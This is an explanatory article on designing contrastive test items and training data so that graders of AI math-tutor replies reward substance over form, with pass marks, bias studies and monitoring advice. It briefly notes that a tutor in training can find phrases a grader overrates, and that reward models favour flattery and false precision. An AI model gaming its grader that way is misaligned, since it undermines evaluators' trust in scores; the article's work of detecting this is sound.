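Suppose a student writes that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 "because 35 is bigger than 4". Each of these replies has 12 words and a fairly neutral tone.

| Type | Reply |
|---|---|
| Focused question | "How many tenths are there in 0.35, and how many in 0.4?" |
| Matching command | "Count the tenths in 0.35, and then count the tenths in 0.4." |
| Useful statement | "0.35 has three tenths and a bit more, but 0.4 has four." |
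| Empty question | "How do you feel about your answer, now that you have finished?" |
| Empty command | "Tell me how you feel about your answer, now you have finished." |
| Giveaway question | "Isn't 0.4 really the same as 0.40, which is more than 0.35?" |
| Misaimed question | "When you compare 35 and 4, which of the two is bigger?" |

As in the two-by-two design, the focused question differs from the matching command only in form and from the empty question only in substance. Comparing the useful statement with the empty question tests whether a grader favors substance or form.

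The misaimed question asks about something the student already knows and may reinforce the mistake. Without this question, every reply with a number would be more specific than every reply without one, and a grader could score well just by checking for digits.

### Pairs for hedges and prompts to reflect

Items that test hedging must include cases where doubt is justified and cases where it isn't. One way to do this is to use the same two replies, "You compared 35 with 4" and "You may have compared 35 with 4", for two different students. If the student has said they compared 35 with 4, the plain version is better because there is nothing to doubt. If the student has written only "0.35 > 0.4", the hedged version is better because the tutor is guessing at the cause. A grader that always rewards hedges, or always penalises them, will get exactly half of these pairs right.

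Some pairs should use false precision. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that one reward model favoured answers with added figures for uncertainty, such as an unsupported "80–90% confidence" in a prediction. A tutor might similarly say, "I'm about 80% sure you compared 35 with 4."

Contrastive versions of a reflection prompt need to differ only in what the student is asked to reflect on. Changing "Before we go on, look back at your answer" to "Before we go on, look back at the tenths" gives the student something specific to check. A third version should point to something specific but irrelevant, so that the grader can't pass by rewarding every prompt that names something specific.

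### Blind labels and what to drop

Several teachers should then label the replies without knowing who wrote them, which type each was meant to be or how the grader scored them. The developer drops pairs on which the teachers disagree, but should choose carefully how many teachers must agree. If five teachers choose at random between two equally good replies, at least four of them will make the same choice 37.5% of the time. Requiring all five to agree reduces this to about 6%.

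A forced choice also works poorly for pairs that differ only in form. Teachers may see no real difference between the focused question and the matching command, so their choices will split, and the rule would remove the pairs that test whether a grader ignores question marks. Teachers therefore need the option to call two replies equal, and the developer should keep pairs that most teachers call equal.

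Dropping disputed pairs makes the test easier than real tutoring, so passing it is only a minimum standard for a grader. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, had four people compare replies from MRBench, the dataset of labelled tutor replies. The four agreed perfectly on pairs whose labelled scores were far apart, but their kappa was 0.62 on closer pairs. On one of the closer pairs, three people preferred a question that let the student discover an inconsistency, and the fourth preferred a more direct reminder.

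### Setting a pass mark

Developers can use the items to decide whether a grader is good enough before it scores any tutors. Suppose a grader gets these invented results on 200 pairs:

| Better reply | Worse reply | Pairs | Grader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused question | Empty command | 80 | 79 (99%) |
| Focused question | Empty question | 50 | 49 (98%) |
| Useful statement | Empty command | 40 | 39 (98%) |
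| Useful statement | Empty question | 30 | 13 (43%) |
| All pairs | | 200 | 180 (90%) |

This grader comfortably passes if the pass mark is 85% overall, but fails if it is 80% for each row, because it rates the empty question above the useful statement more than half the time. The other rows hide this failure in the overall score, just as high agreement hid form bias in the earlier example of 100 replies.

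The total is misleading partly because of the mix of pairs. A rule that always picked the reply with a question mark, and guessed when both or neither had one, would get about 125 of the 200 pairs right. If the first and last rows had the same number of pairs, this rule would do no better than chance.

Thirty pairs are also too few for a reliable pass mark. A grader that judges 70% of such pairs correctly in the long run would get 24 or more out of 30, and so pass, about 16% of the time. With 100 pairs, it would get 80 or more less than 2% of the time.

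Real graders with similar accuracy can differ in how often irrelevant cues change their verdicts. Zhou and colleagues tested judges with 12 kinds of irrelevant cue. Two reward models were almost equally accurate on unedited pairs, at 83.1% and 83.0%, but inserting the cues reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and only 11.4% of the second's.

Pass marks should guard against opposite errors. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, set two limits for a programming tutor whose replies are checked by an LLM judge. The judge could reject no more than 5% of replies to honest requests for help. When scripted students pressed for answers, at least 95% of the tutor's turns had to stay within the permitted level of help. A judge that rejected everything would fail the first test, and one that approved everything would probably fail the second.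 The first and last rows of the table serve the same purpose for form bias, because a grader that had begun to penalize questions would start to fail the first row.

### Examples in the judge's prompt

The easiest way to use the items is to put a few in an LLM judge's prompt, each with the teachers' verdict and a reason based on what the student still has to work out. The examples should include both an empty question that loses to a useful statement and a focused question that beats an empty command, because if the question lost every time, the judge might learn to prefer statements.

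There is little evidence that contrastive calibration items help. Petukhova and Kochmar tried four prompts with three LLM judges on 337 pairs of replies that people had compared. One prompt listed six qualities of a good reply and illustrated them with contrasting replies, while another gave only written guidelines. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 66%, and the guidelines-only prompt did best. But the prompts differed in other ways, and none of the examples was designed to separate form from substance. The models were also much weaker than those available in late 2026.

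A third prompt introduced a bias through its checklist, which instructed the judge to prefer a reply that asked the student a question over one that gave the same guidance directly. If the same prompt included contrastive examples, the judge would have to weigh them against that rule.

### A reward model trained on small revisions

Contrastive pairs can also serve as training data for a reward model. Petukhova and Kochmar had Claude Sonnet 4 revise the tutor replies in MRBench. Claude improved weak replies in one respect at a time, for example by identifying the mistake or addressing the student's central misunderstanding, and then in all respects at once. It also made good replies worse in one respect at a time and wrote versions with factual errors. Petukhova and Kochmar paired each revision with its original, and some revisions with one another.

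This produced 11,346 training pairs after they removed some pairs from the easiest group. Two annotators checked samples and agreed with 97% and 92% of the rankings. Another 2,979 pairs came from MRBench's existing labels, which the researchers weighted by importance. For instance, locating the mistake counted 20 times as much as tone, whereas the *MathTutorBench* reward model weighted every criterion equally.

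The table gives accuracy on 414 pairs ranked according to human preferences.

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted labels only | 0.5 billion | 68% |
| Revised pairs only | 0.5 billion | 69% |
| Weighted labels and all revised pairs | 0.5 billion | 69% |
| Weighted labels and revisions that better identify the mistake | 0.5 billion | 74% |
| Weighted labels and revisions that better target the misunderstanding | 0.5 billion | 74% |
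| *MathTutorBench* reward model | 1.5 billion | 69% |
| RewardAnything, a general model | 8 billion | 68% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general model | 8 billion | 64% |

The best versions beat general models 16 times their size, which suggests that a few hundred well-chosen pairs can help a small grader more than thousands of mixed ones. However, the two versions that scored 74% were the best of 14 such combinations, all compared on the same test pairs. Their advantage over the version trained only on weighted labels would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for that many attempts. Larger models trained on the same two combinations gained at most one point.

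The test pairs also reflect the preferences of graduates in computer science or language processing, who weren't necessarily teachers. In one pair, a student answers 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. The annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" to a reply that explained the order of operations and invited another try. Their choice is defensible because the tutor doesn't know where 99 came from (adding first would give 66). But the reply they preferred is the generic question quoted earlier, which the researchers use as an example of good scaffolding. The study doesn't report the model's accuracy on pairs that contrast an empty question with a useful statement, so the model's 74% accuracy is a poor guide to form bias.

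Petukhova and Kochmar warn that using a single model to write all the revisions may introduce its own style or bias, and that the results may not resemble natural tutoring. The risk is greatest in the two best combinations, because Claude's version was always the better reply in their revised pairs. The reward model could therefore learn to recognise Claude's style instead of good teaching. MRBench includes replies from an earlier Sonnet model, so favouring that style might even have raised the test score. The researchers suggest using several models or involving people in the writing. It would also help to balance the pairs so that each writer's revisions lose as often as they win.

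A revision may also change more than its writer intended. Zhou and colleagues discarded 11.9% of their generated training pairs because the supposedly worse reply was no longer worse. In one of these, the model was only supposed to add attractive formatting, but it turned a weak reply into a useful guide to debating. When people checked 100 of the remaining pairs, they found the intended cue in 87% and judged that the better reply was still better in 96%.

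### Whether the gains carry over to new kinds of item

Most of the evidence on contrastive training comes from general chat. The usual method starts with two answers that people have ranked. A language model adds a surface feature, such as length or confident wording, to the worse answer or writes a new bad answer with that feature. The reward model is then trained to keep preferring the better answer. Bharadwaj et al. used this method for the five features they had tested, including vagueness and flattery, and Zhou et al. used it for their irrelevant cues. He et al. first searched for features that a reward model favoured, then trained three models against them and tested those models on Zhou et al.'s benchmark.

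| Study | Measure | Without contrastive pairs | With contrastive pairs | Cues in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Disagreement with the human majority | 39.4% | 32.5% | Same as in training |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama model | Correct verdicts reversed by a cue | 31.2% | 9.3% | Same as in training |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen model | Correct verdicts reversed by a cue | 33.3% | 12.2% | Same as in training |
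| He and colleagues, FsfairX | Benchmark score | 65.1 | 70.4 | Partly new |
| He and colleagues, RM-Mistral | Benchmark score | 70.1 | 74.5 | Partly new |
| He and colleagues, Skywork | Benchmark score | 76.4 | 76.6 | Partly new |

The models improved most on cues they had trained on. On the separate benchmark, two models improved by four or five points, while the strongest barely changed. The comparison models had received the same amount of ordinary training data, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gains. But the training cues included padding and assertive wording, which resemble two of the benchmark's cues.

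Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, provide the best evidence of gains on new kinds of item. They trained reward models on pairs that differed in substance and pairs labelled as ties. They then tested the models on 23 kinds of alteration that should not affect a verdict, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text, none of which they had deliberately trained on. One model beat the comparison models on 21 of the 23, with an overall gain in accuracy of up to 9.1%, though some scores on ordinary chat fell.

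None of these studies trained or tested a grader on tutoring questions. Their results make it plausible that contrastive pairs would reduce a grader's preference for empty questions, but the benefit would probably shrink on wording absent from the training pairs.

Deleting suspect training pairs is simpler than writing new ones, but it may reduce accuracy more. *MathTutorBench*, for instance, could have dropped pairs in which a question ranks above a statement. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested a similar approach after adding false preferences for bold text and lists to about 2% of a training set. Filtering the data only partly reduced the bias, and the model's score on a general benchmark dropped substantially.

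### How training can turn a grader against questions

If every training pair shows a question losing, a grader can learn that questions are bad. Imagine a very simple grader:

score = q × (1 if the reply is a question, otherwise 0) + s × (1 if it has substance, otherwise 0)

Suppose a grader's score is the sum of s, the credit for useful content, and q, the credit for being phrased as a question. When a training pair ranks a focused question above an empty one, the scores differ by s, so training raises s and doesn't change q. If the pair instead ranks a useful statement above an empty question, the scores differ by s − q, and training can widen the gap by lowering q. If q falls below zero, which this pair doesn't prevent, the grader would rate a focused question below a command with the same content.

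Bharadwaj and colleagues saw overcorrection of this kind. Their training reduced the reward models' disagreement with people about vagueness by 22.8 percentage points but increased it for list formatting, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before training, the models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was weaker, so there was no excess preference to remove.

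Zhou and colleagues' results suggest the same problem. After contrastive training, their Llama model judged 77.2% of the original pairs correctly, but 83.7% of the pairs with inserted cues. A grader that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both, so this one had probably learned that a cue usually marks the worse answer. Their measure of bias counts only correct verdicts that become wrong, so it can't detect this. They did find that adding more contrastive pairs eventually harmed general judgement. For an LLM judge, moving from one contrastive pair for every four ordinary pairs to equal numbers lowered accuracy on one general benchmark from 60.7% to 53.2% without reducing bias.

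Pairs labelled as ties can prevent overcorrection. If d is the difference between the two scores, Srivastava and colleagues use

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they are one point apart in either direction. For the focused question and the matching command, d equals q, so training pulls q back towards zero. The developer should use this loss only for pairs that teachers rated equal. If teachers give the question slightly more credit, forcing q to zero would be another error.

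Every version that Srivastava and colleagues trained with ties was more robust than the one trained only on differences in substance. Their main method of making ties attaches two answers to an unrelated question, which makes both irrelevant. They chose it partly because rewriting the surface of an answer can change its substance. A tutoring version could attach the focused question and the useful statement about decimals to a mistake about triangles, where neither would help. The empty question wouldn't work here, because it applies to triangles as well as decimals.

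A developer can check for overcorrection by reporting results separately for pairs in which the better reply has more of a feature and pairs in which it has less. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does this for features such as length and exclamation marks. It notes that debiasing methods often improve results on one group but worsen them on the other. Its own method improved accuracy on pairs in which the better reply had less of a feature, and maintained overall performance.

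### Hidden checks during use

A grader that passes before release can still get worse, for example when a provider updates the underlying model. A tutor in training can also find new phrases that the grader overrates. To catch the first problem, a developer can mix unlabeled calibration items in with the live replies, in the same format. If the grader was originally correct on 90% of the pairs that set a useful statement against an empty question, it should get about 45 of 50 such pairs right each week. A score of only 35 would be very unlikely by chance.

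Fixed items may miss new phrases, so the developer also has to look at live replies. Pisan's system has a stronger model re-check risky turns every night, and Pisan used the judge's stated reasons for rejecting replies to find what needed fixing. But the stronger model may share the judge's bias, and live replies have no teacher's label to compare with its verdict. Teachers could label a sample of the highest-scoring replies and turn the overrated ones into new items.

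Hidden items stop being a fair test if the grader has trained on them. The seven replies about decimals share much of their wording, so a developer who trains on one pair and tests on another has already shown the grader part of the test. Each mistake and all its replies should therefore be used only for training or only for testing. Mistakes used as examples in a judge's prompt should stay out of the test too. Published items may end up in the training data of future language models, so some should stay private.

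Leakage is already a concern in tutoring research because the datasets overlap. MRBench takes some of its conversations from Bridge, so Petukhova and Kochmar removed the shared ones before testing on Bridge. One of their best models and the *MathTutorBench* reward model then both scored 83%. The *MathTutorBench* model scored only 69% on Petukhova and Kochmar's own human-ranked pairs, even though it may have seen some of them in training. They conclude that Bridge is an easier test, and the novices' generic replies are a likely reason.

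### Items for other subjects

Bridge and MRBench cover only mathematics, where a teacher can often say exactly what a student has misunderstood. A student interpreting a poem may not have made an error, and "What makes you think that?" may be the best reply. A grader trained only on mathematics items could learn that such general questions are always the worse reply.

Items also need to include longer conversations. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single exchanges in English, but a question that helps the first time may be empty when the tutor repeats it. An item could show the same reply early in one conversation and for the third time in another, with a separate label for each. A developer who wants to grade history tutors will need history teachers to write and label the items, and should expect general questions to be preferred more often than in arithmetic.
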